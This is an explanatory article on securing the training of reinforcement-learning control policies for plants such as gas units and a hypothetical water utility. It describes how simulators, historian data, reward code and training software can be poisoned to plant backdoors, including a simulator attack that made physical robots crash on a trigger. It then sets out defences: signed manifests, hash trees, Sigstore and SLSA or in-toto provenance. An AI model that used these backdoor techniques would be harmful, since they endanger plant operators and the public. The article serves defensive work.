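# Protecting the training of industrial control policies against tampering

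## How an industrial control policy is produced and where it can be tampered with

A control policy is a function that turns a plant's sensor readings into commands, and it is learned by a computer instead of written by an engineer. Some policies control actuators directly, opening a valve or changing a pump's speed. Others choose setpoints, which are target values, such as a tank level or column temperature, for a lower-level conventional controller to reach. A few chemical and gas plants already run such policies on live equipment. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts the policy to increase the reward.

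Trial and error on a live distillation column would be slow and dangerous, so the trials happen in a simulator. The simulator is a software model of the plant, with a solver (which computes how levels, flows and temperatures change), physical parameters, and calibration files that fit the model to one site. The simulator presents a state, the policy returns an action, the simulator computes the next state, and a piece of code scores the result, in a loop that runs millions of times.

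A policy can also learn from the plant's historian, the database that stores time-stamped sensor readings and commands. Because this log is fixed, training cannot test actions that the plant's staff never took or draw on data from conditions that the log does not contain. Engineers often combine the two methods by calibrating simulators with historian data. Either way, the policy's behaviour depends on files and machines that the plant's own engineers may never see, and someone who alters them can change what the policy does.

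### How it differs from PID and model predictive control

Most industrial loops run on PID control (proportional-integral-derivative). The controller takes the error *e*, the gap between a setpoint and its measurement, and computes a command

*u(t) = K_p·e(t) + K_i·∫e dt + K_d·de/dt*

from the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. An engineer tunes three numbers per loop and can read all three afterwards. Yokogawa's *AI Control Learning Service*, a product page from the Japanese control-system maker, grants that PID is precise when conditions are straightforward, and puts its difficulties in large disturbances and long dead time (the delay between a command and its effect). Gu (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adds processes whose many inputs interact in non-linear ways. Gu's remedy, which has a simulated benchmark behind it and no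 plant, is a compromise: a learned policy discovers good operating parameters, and an ordinary tuned PID controller uses them.

Model predictive control (MPC) uses an explicit model of the plant during operation. At each step, it calculates which sequence of moves has the best predicted result over a period ahead, within written limits. It makes the first move, then repeats the calculation with new measurements. Fitting the model takes work. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), which reports a home heating trial, describes a fitting process with several stages. In that trial, both the MPC and the learned controller chose a room temperature and left the heat pump to its manufacturer's controller, so MPC and a learned controller can occupy the same place in a system.

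A learned policy does most of its optimising in advance, leaving little to do at run time except arithmetic on the sensor readings. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* credits the learned controllers there with finding strategies "without predefined models". That is a little misleading, because they trained in a simulator, which is a model of the plant. This matters for security because control engineers can open an MPC's model and limits at the plant, whereas the model behind a learned policy can stay with whoever did the training, while the plant receives only the finished network.

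### Policies now at work

At Fadhili, in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated agents (learned controllers) each run part of the acid gas removal unit, which uses an amine solvent to strip corrosive gases from raw natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) announced the project that October. According to Engineer Live, Yokogawa trained the agents in a detailed simulator against a wide range of disturbances, then introduced them one subsection at a time. The agents work through Aramco's existing distributed control system, the network of controllers that runs the plant. Preliminary results show 10–15% less amine and steam use and about 5% less electricity use.

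The older case is at Yokkaichi in Japan, where a policy controls two valves on a butadiene distillation column at ENEOS Materials. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written summary on a French news site, reports a 35-day trial in January and February 2022 and formal adoption in March 2023. Yokogawa supplied the learning algorithm, which it developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. In a release reprinted in Jotup's *In a World First, Yokogawa’s Autonomous Control AI Is Officially Adopted*, Yokogawa claims that the policy uses 40% less steam than manual control, a vendor's figure from a single site.

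Yokogawa has since added the method to its products. AI functions come as standard in its new control system from 19 November 2026, according to the company's Japanese announcement, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Le Fil IA describes a block inside the field controller that runs the trained model and can be watched by staff on their usual screens, as they would watch a PID loop. The customer evaluates the model before it goes live. Customers can also train models themselves with a software package that Yokogawa (2023) launched for its smaller controllers, with consulting and a training course as optional extras.

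A learned controller can perform worse on real equipment than in simulation even if nobody has tampered with it. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) compares a learned controller with a rule-based one. Over 90 simulated days, energy cost 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour under the learned controller and 8.8 under the rule-based one. Over three days of real operation, the learned controller was more expensive, at 8.6 cents against 8.3, and its deviation in security of supply, which the paper measures as a temperature, was 3.5 K against 1.1 K. It also never used one of the combined heat and power units, either in simulation or in reality. The real trial was short, but an unintended mismatch between simulator and plant can apparently cause losses as large as a cautious saboteur would aim for, and odd behaviour alone is poor evidence of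 tampering.

### A water utility as an example

Consider a water utility, invented here to have definite numbers to work with. Its control policy reads 20 sensors and sets four pump speeds every five minutes, which makes 105,120 decisions a year. The policy is a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the layer before it and adds a constant, so the number of adjustable parameters is

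(20 × 256 + 256) + (256 × 256 + 256) + (256 × 4 + 4) = 72,196.

The policy file is about 289 kB at four bytes per parameter. Training takes 10 million simulated steps, which one processor core running 500 steps a second completes in about 5.6 hours. If each step represents one decision covering five minutes of operation, training simulates about 95 years.

Nobody can tell what the pumps will do on a given night by reading the policy's 72,196 parameters, whereas an experienced engineer could judge by eye the 12 tuning numbers that four PID loops for the same pumps would have.

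### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Poisoning means altering a simulator, dataset or reward so that the trained policy behaves as the attacker wants. The policy may simply perform badly, or it may contain a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen input, the trigger, appears. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) uses "poisoning" only for attacks on overall performance, which people often notice at once, and classes backdoors separately because they are nearly undetectable until the trigger appears. The wider definition suits a plant better because the same altered file can lead to either outcome.

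For the utility, a trigger would be a pattern in the 20 readings that normal operation does not produce. Acceptance tests draw on normal operation, perhaps with a list of known upsets added. A simulated month gives 8,640 decisions and a simulated year 105,120, but if the trigger appears in neither, the longer test reveals no more about the backdoor than the shorter one. Testing every input is impractical because even with only ten distinct levels per sensor, there are 10^20 combinations, and a computer checking a billion of them a second would need more than 3,000 years.

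Vendors promote learned control partly for how it handles unfamiliar conditions. In a release on its control system, Yokogawa (2025) defines autonomous control AI as responding to "unexperienced situations to a certain extent". A trigger planted through tampering would also lie among unfamiliar inputs.

### The stages of production and who holds them

Production starts with the plant model and its calibration. For the utility, this is a hydraulic model of tanks, mains and pumps. Control over the model is commonly split between a software house, which supplies the solver, and the vendor or the operator (the company that runs the process), which fits the parameters. Petro-SIM, a process simulator for refineries and chemical plants, follows this pattern. BIC Magazine's *KBC, a Yokogawa company, releases Petro-SIM 7.7* reports that users can feed plant data into the simulation so that the model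 corrects itself against real conditions. A tamperer at the software house could change how the solver responds to certain commands for every customer at once. A tamperer with access only to the calibration files could misstate a pump's efficiency curve, and the policy would learn to waste energy at that one site.

The data used to calibrate a simulator comes from the historian, a database that the operator normally holds. An engineer or contractor often exports this data to a file and sends it on. While the file is being prepared or sent, a tamperer could delete a week of low-pressure events or shift one sensor's timestamps relative to the others. A simulator fitted to the altered file will be wrong even though nobody has touched its code. A policy trained directly on the log has only the exported file to learn from.

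The reward code is usually short and easy to read, and whoever runs the training tends to write it from the operator's stated aims. The utility's code might subtract the cost of electricity and a penalty for low pressure at customers' taps. Someone who cut the penalty, or switched it off at certain tank levels, would get a policy with excellent scores. A reviewer who recomputed those scores with the same altered code would find nothing wrong.

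The training software can also be tampered with. It includes the learning algorithm, the numerical libraries beneath it, and sometimes ready-made agents from outside. The vendor usually chooses this software, but outsiders may have written much of it. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor through a single software component. The backdoor survived a full retraining of the model, as would be expected if the retraining used the same component. Liu and colleagues planted a backdoor with less access, by supplying an outside agent that the victim's policy trained against and that made only legal moves in the game. With 3% of training experience affected, the trigger later produced the planted action more than 90% of the time, and the victim's average score fell by 80%. A plant simulator that includes someone else's controller for a neighbouring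 unit may be vulnerable to a similar attack, though Liu and colleagues did not test one.

The training computer may be a workstation at the vendor or a rented machine in a data centre. While the job is running, its administrator can access everything mentioned so far, including values held only in memory. The administrator could therefore alter the policy without changing the digest (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of a file changes) of any input file on disk.

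The last step is export to the controller. Software converts the network into a form that the controller can run, together with the constants that scale sensor units to network inputs, and an engineer from the vendor or the operator loads it. Someone tampering at this step does not need to have taken part in the training. Vyas and colleagues describe another attack, which works on a finished policy, requires no training, validation or test data, and evaded two leading backdoor defences. They tested both of their attacks on six Atari video games. At the utility, the whole target would be one 289 kB file and its scaling constants.

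Separate safeguards limit the damage a tampered policy can do. Fadhili and Yokkaichi both kept their safety interlocks, the independent devices that shut equipment down at a dangerous limit, and the Yokkaichi production team says it can stop the AI and go back to normal operation. But interlocks act only at those limits. A policy could waste steam or wear out pumps for months without reaching one, and staff will stop the AI only if they notice something is wrong.

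### What a malicious simulator can do

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, provides the most direct evidence on simulators. Its attacker develops and releases a simulator. The victim adopts it, adds a task and a reward, then trains and deploys a policy. The attacker does not know the task and can neither see nor change the rewards. These limits are realistic for robotics, where common simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet return only states and users compute the reward outside them. Earlier backdoor attacks generally needed access to the rewards, and some needed access to the training machine's memory. Liu and colleagues object that an attacker with that much control would hardly need a backdoor. In the simulator attack, the attacker can change only how the simulator behaves. On a small share of steps, the simulator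 alters the state it reports or what follows from an action.

Rathbun and colleagues measure attack success and stealth. Attack success is the share of triggered states in which the policy takes the action the attacker chose. For continuous actions, they count a success when every component of the action is within 0.2 of its target. Stealth is how closely the policy's ordinary reward matches that of a clean policy trained with the same algorithm. They also prove, under a mild assumption about the task, that any policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator takes the attacker's chosen action in every triggered state and is optimal for the untampered task. More training therefore doesn't protect the victim, because it brings the policy closer to doing both.

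Real training stops short of the optimum, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem. Three of the tasks are standard MuJoCo movement tasks, with the trigger present in 1% of training steps. Rathbun and colleagues built two more based on real robots. In Intersection, a wheeled Turtlebot has to cross a junction without hitting another robot, and in Waiter, a Fetch robot carries a ball to a table. Each figure below is an average over 100 test runs and five training seeds (separate training runs from different random starting points), all in simulation.

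| Task | Attack success | Ordinary reward, backdoored policy | Ordinary reward, clean policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 1,627.8 | 1,736.3 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 2,321.5 | 2,085.4 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 226.7 | 238.4 |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 392.7 | 441.3 |

In Hopper and Reacher, the backdoored policies did slightly better than the clean ones. The 6% loss in Half Cheetah is a little more than one standard deviation of the clean policies' scores. Waiter looks worse for the attacker, since the average fell by 11% and the standard deviation rose from 19 to 89. An operator with several clean policies for comparison might have spotted that, but one who buys a single policy has nothing to compare it with. Ordinary testing can catch an older attack that tampers with rewards, which reached 99.8% success in Intersection but reduced the ordinary reward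 to 158.6.

In four Atari games, attacks with the trigger in only 0.3% of training steps succeeded 97.6% to 99.9% of the time. At a rate of 1%, the water utility's 10 million training steps would include 100,000 with the trigger. A reviewer who sampled 1,000 steps at random from the training log would get about ten triggered ones, and would still have to recognise them.

Rathbun and colleagues then moved backdoored policies onto the physical robots. With the trigger in view, the Turtlebot accelerated into the junction and crashed, and the Fetch robot swung sharply left and dropped the ball. They knew of no earlier demonstration of a backdoor causing harmful behaviour in a real robot. The evidence from the physical robots is limited to demonstrations and a comparison of recorded speeds from two runs in Intersection. The paper's success rates all come from simulation.

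It is uncertain how far the result carries over to plants. The tests used robots and games, not plant equipment such as pumps, columns or boilers. In the MuJoCo tasks, the trigger was an extra flag added to the policy's input, and a plant may have no spare input for one. An attacker would then have to produce a pattern in real sensor readings, which probably requires access to a sensor, the network or the process itself. The robot tasks partly answer this objection because their trigger was visible to a depth camera. But their simulators closely matched the real settings, and the energy-system trial suggests that industry cannot count on such a match. The experiments are strong evidence that an attacker can insert a backdoor through the simulator alone, but they describe no industrial case, so they are not evidence that anyone has done this to a working plant.

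Rathbun and colleagues know of no existing defence that applies directly. Methods that screen a policy's inputs after deployment need clean training data as a baseline, which a tampered simulator cannot provide. Monitoring the training is also difficult, because engineers already vary simulators on purpose to prepare policies for differences between the model and the real world, and tampering can look like that variation. For now, they advise using open-source or in-house simulators whose code someone can inspect, though they warn that inspection is not infallible. A utility that buys its simulator as a compiled program cannot follow this advice without the supplier's help. Even with the source code, it needs some assurance that the training run used a simulator built from that code.

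## Signing and versioning simulators, datasets and reward code

A signed manifest helps assure an operator that training used the simulator they inspected. It lists every file that enters training, with its version and digest, and one signature covers the whole list. The operator first lists everything that influences training, computes the digests, and writes the manifest. After a second person reviews it, the operator signs it, stores it where nobody can overwrite it, and verifies it before each run. The signature shows that the files have not changed since approval, and whose key approved them. Signing does little to show that the files were sound when they were approved.

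### Listing what influences training

A file that nobody lists gets no protection, so this step deserves the most time. The simulator's part of the manifest should contain:

- the solver binary, with its step size and error tolerances, since these can change the computed flows and levels
- the plant parameters, such as pipe lengths, tank volumes and pump curves
- the calibration files
- the randomisation settings, which control how widely the simulator varies its parameters between trials
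- the container image, a packaged copy of the operating-system files and numerical libraries that training runs on
- any licensed components that arrive without source code.

People can get a different container image without noticing, because image names often end in a tag such as "latest", which the supplier can later point at another image. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, therefore tells users to sign an image by its digest.

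For a licensed component, the operator can record the supplier, the version, the digest of the file as received, and the result of checking the supplier's signature. SLSA, a framework for securing software supply chains, has a draft format for such entries. These entries help trace a bad component later, but they cannot prove that the supplier built it from uncompromised code. Each randomisation setting needs a written reason for its value, because the simulator tampering that Rathbun and colleagues demonstrated can look like ordinary randomisation.

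The rest of the list covers the reward code, the training script and its settings, the random seeds, the data, and any ready-made agent or partly trained network that the run starts from. One way to test the list is to copy only the listed files to a clean machine, disconnect it from the network and start training. If the run fails, something is missing. A solver that fetches parameters from its maker's server will rightly fail this test, because a manifest cannot cover files downloaded during the run.

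### Historian data

The operator should run a historian query once, save the result as a file, sign that file rather than the query, and train only from it. The same query can return different rows a week later, after late readings arrive or somebody corrects a fault. For the water utility, a year's export has 105,120 rows. If the manifest records that count, the operator can detect a missing week, which would reduce it to 103,104. This check catches little beyond simple deletions, since a careful tamperer would fill the week with plausible readings.

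The filtering scripts should be listed in the manifest with the raw export. Engineers routinely drop rows that look like sensor faults, but a script that drops every row below a certain pressure also removes real low-pressure events that the policy needs to learn from. If the manifest lists the raw file, the script and the filtered file, anyone can rerun the script and compare the output's digest with the one recorded for the filtered file.

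A signature on an export protects the data only from the moment of export. If someone edited the historian before that, the operator signs the edits too. Signing closer to the instrument protects more of the data's path. A sensor with its own key could sign each reading as it leaves the device, but many plant sensors send only an analogue current and have no processor to hold a key. It is more realistic to sign at the gateway, a small computer that collects readings from a group of instruments. But the gateway would also sign false readings from a tampered cable, and even a sensor that signs its own readings cannot detect that someone is warming its temperature probe.

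Signing readings at source also takes some work that signing an export avoids. If each reading is signed separately, a missing one can go undetected, so the gateway has to number the readings or sign them in linked batches. Many historians save space by discarding readings that lie close to a straight line between their neighbours. A signature over the full series will not match what remains, so the operator has to keep the signed originals somewhere else.

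*OT Pact* (gHale, 2026) reports that IBM Consulting will sell a system from the London company Tributech that attaches proof of authenticity to plant data from its source to the point of use. The system connects through common industrial protocols (OPC-UA, MQTT and Modbus) and runs on a gateway or inside a device. The companies give no technical detail or test results to support their claims. For a first control policy, a signed data export is probably sensible, with gateway signing for the few most important readings.

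### Digests and hash trees

A digest function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length number. The most common, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, written as 64 characters. A toy digest function starts with a total of zero. For each value in the file, it multiplies the total by 31, adds the value, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 9,973.

Suppose the utility's file for pump 3 lists efficiencies of 58, 71, 79, 76 and 64 per cent at five flow rates. The running total is then 58, 1869, 8153, 3494, 8648, so the digest is 8648. If someone lowers the middle value from 79 to 69, the digest becomes 9011.

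The toy version is useless for security, because adding 1 to one value and subtracting 31 from the next leaves the digest unchanged. A real digest function must make it impractical to find any two files with the same digest (collision resistance), or to find a file that produces a given digest (preimage resistance). Nobody has published a way to do either with SHA-256.

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, combines many digests into one. It computes a digest of each pair of digests, then does the same with the results until one digest remains at the top. In the manifest below, the pump-curve digests come from the calculation above and the other seven file digests are arbitrary. The first pair gives 31 × 4127 + 8648 = 136,585, which leaves a remainder of 6936 when divided by 9,973.

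| Entry in the manifest | Digest as approved | Digest after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Solver binary | 4127 | 4127 |
| Pump 3 efficiency curve | 8648 | **9011** |
| Pipe and tank parameters | 2950 | 2950 |
| Calibration file | 7316 | 7316 |
| Randomisation settings | 5839 | 5839 |
| Reward code | 1604 | 1604 |
| Historian export | 9271 | 9271 |
| Container image | 3468 | 3468 |
| Top digest | 1558 | **1346** |

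In the approved version, the four pairs give the digests 6936, 9009, 3099 and 1652. These combine into 4619 and 7964, which combine into the top digest, 1558. Altering the efficiency value changes its own digest, and also changes 6936 to 7299, 4619 to 5899 and the top digest to 1346. The other 11 of the tree's 15 digests stay the same.

For eight files, a single digest of the plain list would reveal the change just as well, but the tree helps when the parties will not share everything. An engineer at the utility can check the pump curve against the top digest using only the curve and three other digests (4127, 9009 and 7964), so the software house can keep its solver private.

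Datasets that keep growing suit a different construction. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, a research system for checking models and datasets on graphics processors, use lattice hashing, which adds up the digests of the individual records:

*LtHash(M₁, …, M_k) = h(M₁) + … + h(M_k) mod q*

Here *h* is an ordinary digest function, and the sum adds its outputs component by component. If two datasets share no records, the digest of the combined set is the sum of their digests. The utility could therefore add October's readings without reprocessing earlier years, and shuffling the rows during training would not affect the check. Each record must include its timestamp, or a tamperer could reorder the readings unnoticed. In Gan and Ghodsi's scheme, every data provider signs the digest of its own records, which would suit a utility that trains on both its own historian data and a weather service's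 records.

### Review and signature

Someone who did not prepare the manifest then compares it with the last approved version and looks into every digest that differs. In the example, one line out of eight has changed, so the reviewer opens one file and asks why pump 3 has lost ten points of efficiency. The reviewer can read the reward code line by line, but a compiled solver is unreadable, so the reviewer can only check the supplier's signature and ask the supplier what changed.

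The signature then ties the approved manifest to a key. Signing uses a pair of keys, a private one that the signer keeps and a public one that anybody may have. RSA, an older method, shows the principle in a few lines. Take *n* = 61 × 53 = 3233, a public key of 17 and a private key of 2753. To sign the top digest, the signer computes

*1558^2753 mod 3233 = 2737*

and publishes 2737 as the signature. Anyone can then compute

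*2737^17 mod 3233 = 1558*

and compare the answer with the top digest of the files on the machine. With the altered pump curve, those files give 1346 and the check fails. Forging a signature for 1346 requires the private key, which anyone can work out from 3233 by finding its two factors. A real *n* has hundreds of digits, and nobody knows a practical way to factor it. The tools described below mostly use elliptic-curve keys, whose arithmetic is longer but which divide the work between a private and a public key in the same way.

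A public key does not identify its owner, so a certificate authority issues a certificate stating that the key belongs to a named person, company or machine. The verifier then needs a written policy naming the people whose signatures count. If the signer is not named in the policy, the training run should stop, even if the signature is valid. In CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, the user checks the signer's identity against such a policy before checking the files.

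### Choosing the keys

The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification defines a signature file format that works with almost any kind of key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists every file in a bundle with its digest and contains one signature over the list, leaving the original files unchanged. The format was designed for models and datasets, but the tool works on a folder of files, so it should also accept a simulator. At launch, the format did not yet have its own fields for extra information, so row counts, version numbers and reasons for settings should go in a text file inside the folder, where the signature also covers them.

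The companion software, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), signs with a plain key pair, with certificates, or with a hardware token that holds the private key. All three methods can sign and verify without an internet connection. The package's listing still classes it as alpha software, which may be a problem for operators with strict rules about approved tools.

Sigstore also offers signing without a long-lived key. The signer logs in with an existing account, and a certificate authority issues a certificate that ties a fresh key to that account. According to the security vendor Evertrust, the certificate lasts roughly ten minutes, after which a stolen key is useless. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that anyone can still verify the signature years later because the signature and certificate go into a public, append-only log, and the log entry is evidence that the signing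 took place while the certificate was valid. A company that watches the log can also spot an insider signing in its name. Sigstore recommends this method for every machine-learning project.

Sigstore fits a plant network less well. Signing needs a connection to the certificate authority and the log, and Sigstore warns that the log may permanently show the signer's email address. Verification can work offline, but Sigstore's command-line tool fetches its trust material over the internet unless the user supplies a file of trusted keys. GitHub, whose build service uses Sigstore, explains how to carry that file into an isolated network. The keys change a few times a year, so somebody has to keep importing new copies, and between imports the isolated machine cannot detect that a key has been revoked. Chainguard, which sells container images with Sigstore signatures, tells customers on isolated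 networks to skip the log check, which removes the evidence of when the signing happened.

An organisation can instead run a private Sigstore on its own network. Petrov (2026), an engineer who built one, had to set up a certificate authority, two logs and a link to the company's login system. While doing this, he submitted several corrections to the project's installation files.

| Keys | Signing offline | Verifying offline | What the operator has to look after |
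|---|---|---|---|
| Own key pair or certificates | Yes | Yes | The private key, and a list of trusted and revoked keys |
| Public Sigstore | No | Yes, with an imported file of trusted keys | Signers' accounts, log monitoring, fresh copies of the file |
| Private Sigstore | Yes, inside its own network | Yes, inside its own network | Its own certificate authority, logs and login system |

The water utility would sign a manifest perhaps a few times a year. Signing in OMS format with its own key, kept on a hardware token, meets nearly all its needs and works on an isolated network. The utility can get some of the benefit of a public log by keeping a numbered register of every signature, with a copy at another department or at its auditor.

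### Storing and verifying

The manifest and its signature should go on storage that prevents files from being overwritten or deleted for a set period. A copy of the top digest should also go somewhere the vendor cannot access. A SHA-256 digest is 64 characters long, short enough to print on the change-approval form.

Old manifests need to stay readable, and their signatures remain valid. A tamperer could therefore restore last year's files, including a pump curve that the utility has since corrected, and they would pass verification. To prevent this, the order to start training should name the manifest by number, and the verifier should reject any other.

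Software on the training machine checks the signature, recomputes each file's digest and compares it with the manifest. Gan and Ghodsi measured how long hashing takes on an ordinary processor. GPT2-XL, an 8.6 GB language model, took up to 26 seconds, depending on the digest function. The slowest function processed about 330 MB a second. At that rate, the utility's 289 kB policy takes less than a millisecond, ten years of five-minute data from 20 sensors and four pumps (about 210 MB) takes 0.6 seconds, and a 5 GB container image takes 15 seconds. The whole check adds about 16 seconds to a 5.6-hour training run.

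Gan and Ghodsi signed a single digest in 8.94 milliseconds on a GPU and checked 128 signatures together in 128 milliseconds. Their main result was hashing up to 269 times faster than on a CPU, but the utility does not need that speed. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) puts the time to check a 100 GB model at several minutes. A plant would notice a delay like that only if it had a very large archive, for example of video or high-frequency vibration readings.

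Spoczynski and Melara also warn that a file can change between the check and its use. An operator can shorten this interval by copying the files to a read-only disk, verifying them there and immediately starting the run from that copy. File checks don't detect changes that the training machine's administrator makes in memory. Gan and Ghodsi assume in their design that the people running the verification are trustworthy.

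### Unsigned files, stolen keys and signed poison

Signing only the important files in a bundle leaves the others open to tampering. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) tested this with language models in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*. They left the model alone and altered two small files that ship with it, a script that handles the model's output and a settings file. Neither file looked suspicious alone, but together they made the script insert text of the attacker's choosing. On the five systems in the main test, the attack succeeded 91% to 100% of the time without defences, and 75% to 82% of the time when the model was signed but the two small files were not. The signatures probably caused little of the drop, because they did not cover the files that carried the attack. A signature over the full bundle blocks the attack, because changing either file invalidates the signature.

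The inserted text was harmless, and the experiment involved no simulators. But a simulator also combines large programs with small settings files, and a particular value in an unsigned settings file could activate a dormant branch in a solver. Even if each file has its own signature, people can still mix signed files that were never meant to go together, such as this year's solver and last year's calibration, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out.

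Signing tools can leave some files unchecked. Sigstore's signing software skips files belonging to the version-control system Git by default, and its release notes describe an option to ignore files in the folder that are missing from the manifest. An operator should leave that option off, because a simulator may load any settings file it finds.

An attacker who steals the signing key can defeat the scheme more thoroughly, by signing a new manifest for tampered files so that every digest matches. The best-known industrial case is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran through their Siemens controllers. Its makers signed its drivers with private keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron, and Windows accepted the drivers as genuine. The certificates were revoked only after researchers found the malware.

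A hardware token prevents a thief from copying the signing key, but someone who controls the computer while the token is plugged in may still get it to sign. Requiring signatures from two people on separate machines is stronger. Sigstore's short-lived keys leave little to steal, but a thief with the signer's account password can request a new certificate, which only someone watching the log will notice.

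An honest reviewer can sign a poisoned file even when all the signing keys are secure. Enyedi (2026), in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, describes an attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool on which nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depend. A contributor spent a long time earning the project's trust, then hid a backdoor in its test files and made small changes to the build scripts. That contributor's signature would have been genuine. Enyedi proposes repositories in which human reviewers certify each software component before anyone uses it. The proposal is untested, and it might not have stopped the XZ attack, since reviewers already had access to the files.

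At the utility, the equivalent might be a contractor who measures the pumps and reports false efficiencies. The file would arrive through the proper channel, the numbers would look plausible to the reviewer, and the utility would sign the file with the false values in it. Once somebody discovers that they are false, the utility can search its stored manifests for the file's digest to identify every training run that used it. If it also recorded which run produced which policy, it can then identify every affected policy.

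## Recording the training run and tying the installed policy to it

Suppose the water utility holds two valid signatures, one on the manifest of approved training files and one on the finished policy. These signatures don't show that the policy was trained on the approved files. The vendor could have trained it on last year's files, or on a copy with a false pump curve, and signed the result with its usual key. To connect the policy to the approved files, the utility needs a provenance record, a signed statement of which inputs, code and machine produced a given output. It needs one for every step up to the file that the controller runs.

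### SolarWinds: a valid signature on tampered software

Much of the US federal government managed its networks with Orion, software made by the American company SolarWinds. Krebs on Security (2021) reports that intruders' test code first appeared in an Orion update in October 2019. By February 2020, they were inserting a working backdoor into Orion's source code. SolarWinds then signed the tampered software and sent it to customers as a normal update.

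CrowdStrike's technical analysis *SUNSPOT* explains how the backdoor got in. The malware ran on the server that compiled Orion. It replaced one source file with a backdoored version when a build started and restored the original when the build ended. It also checked that the original was the version it expected, because a mismatch could have broken the build and led the developers to investigate. Anyone who computed the file's digest before or after the build would have found nothing wrong.

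Someone who controls a training computer could replace a pump curve after the manifest check and restore it 5.6 hours later. The resulting policy would be different, but nobody would know what its digest should have been. A provenance record helps against this only if the tamperer cannot control what goes into it.

### The fields of a provenance record

The SLSA framework defines a record format for software builds. The format should need little change to describe a training run, because builds and training runs both turn input files into an output file. The utility's record might look like this.

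| SLSA field | Entry for the training run | What the verifier does with it |
|---|---|---|
| subject | Digest of the policy file | Compares it with the file received |
| buildType | Written training procedure, version 3 | Checks that the utility approved this version |
| externalParameters | Manifest number 14 | Compares it with the order to start training, and rejects any extra entry |
| internalParameters | Processor model, number of cores | Keeps it for anyone who repeats the run |
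| resolvedDependencies | Digests of the manifest and every file used | Compares them with the signed manifest |
| builder.id | The vendor's training platform | Checks that the platform is approved and that the right key signed for it |
| startedOn, finishedOn | Start and end times | Asks why, if a 5.6-hour run took nine hours |
| byproducts | Training log, reward curve | Keeps them for an investigation |

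SLSA requires the verifier to check the external parameters, because a user of the platform can set them, and recommends keeping them few and simple. The only external parameter here is therefore a manifest number. The reward settings and random seeds are in files that the manifest covers.

Even at its highest build level, SLSA requires only a "best effort" at completeness in the list of dependencies, so a valid record can omit a file that the training script downloaded. An operator can prevent this by training offline from only the listed files, as in the test of the manifest.

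The builder field requires the most trust. It represents everyone and everything needed to run the training faithfully and write the record, including the hardware and the staff. If any of these is untrustworthy, the other fields may be false.

SLSA's *Build* levels grade how hard a record is to forge. At level 1, a record exists but may be unsigned and is trivial to forge. A vendor who trains on an engineer's workstation and attaches a log is at this level. Level 2 requires training on a hosted platform that signs the record, which protects the policy against changes after training. Level 3 adds protection during training by requiring that one run cannot influence another and that the training script cannot access the signing key.

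An operator can check whether the vendor follows the rule about the signing key by asking where the key is kept. If the training script can read it, a poisoned library running inside the script can sign any record. But even SLSA level 3 depends on the platform itself being sound, and the SolarWinds intruders controlled the build server. SLSA has drafted further levels, called the build environment track, for validating the platform's components.

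### Following the digests to the controller

A training record covers only one of the steps a policy passes through. The open-source framework in-toto connects these steps with a signed plan called a layout. According to CNCF TAG Security's *in-toto Joint Security Assessment* (2019), the layout specifies the steps, who may carry out each one, and how files pass between them. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the command they ran and the digests of the input and output files. For steps done by hand, such as exporting data from the historian, the person runs one command before starting and another when finished.

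The table continues the manifest example, in which the toy digests were 9271 for the historian export and 1558 for the top of the approved manifest. The later digests are arbitrary.

| Step | Authorised signer | Digests in | Digests out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export historian data | Utility's data engineer | None | Export 9271 |
| Approve the manifest | Utility's reviewer | Export 9271 and seven other files | Manifest 1558 |
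| Train | Training platform | Manifest 1558 | Policy 6402 |
| Convert | Vendor's release engineer | Policy 6402, converter 3317 | Controller file 2875 |
| Install | Utility's control engineer | Controller file 2875 | File read back from the controller, 2875 |

The verifier first checks that the layout carries the utility's signature and has not expired, and that the authorised person or machine signed each step. It then traces the file installed on the controller, 2875, back to the training data. The conversion step produced that file from policy 6402, which the platform trained from manifest 1558, which contains export 9271. in-toto's software can make these comparisons automatically, using rules that match one step's inputs to an earlier step's outputs. in-toto's *Layout Creation Example* advises having several project owners sign the layout, so that someone who steals one key cannot rewrite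 it.

If the vendor had trained on the altered pump curve, an accurate record would show manifest 1346. The utility never approved a manifest with that digest, so verification would fail at the training step. If the training machine instead recorded 1558 while using the altered curve, every row would match and verification would pass.

*In-Toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) reports that the framework was effective against 30 past software supply-chain compromises. Those were attacks on ordinary software, so the result is only indirect evidence about training runs. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a paper from the software company JFrog, points out that a signed record can still contain false claims or leave out relevant facts. Signing a record also doesn't prevent someone from deleting it, so the utility should reject a policy if any step's record is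 missing.

### What an AI bill of materials adds

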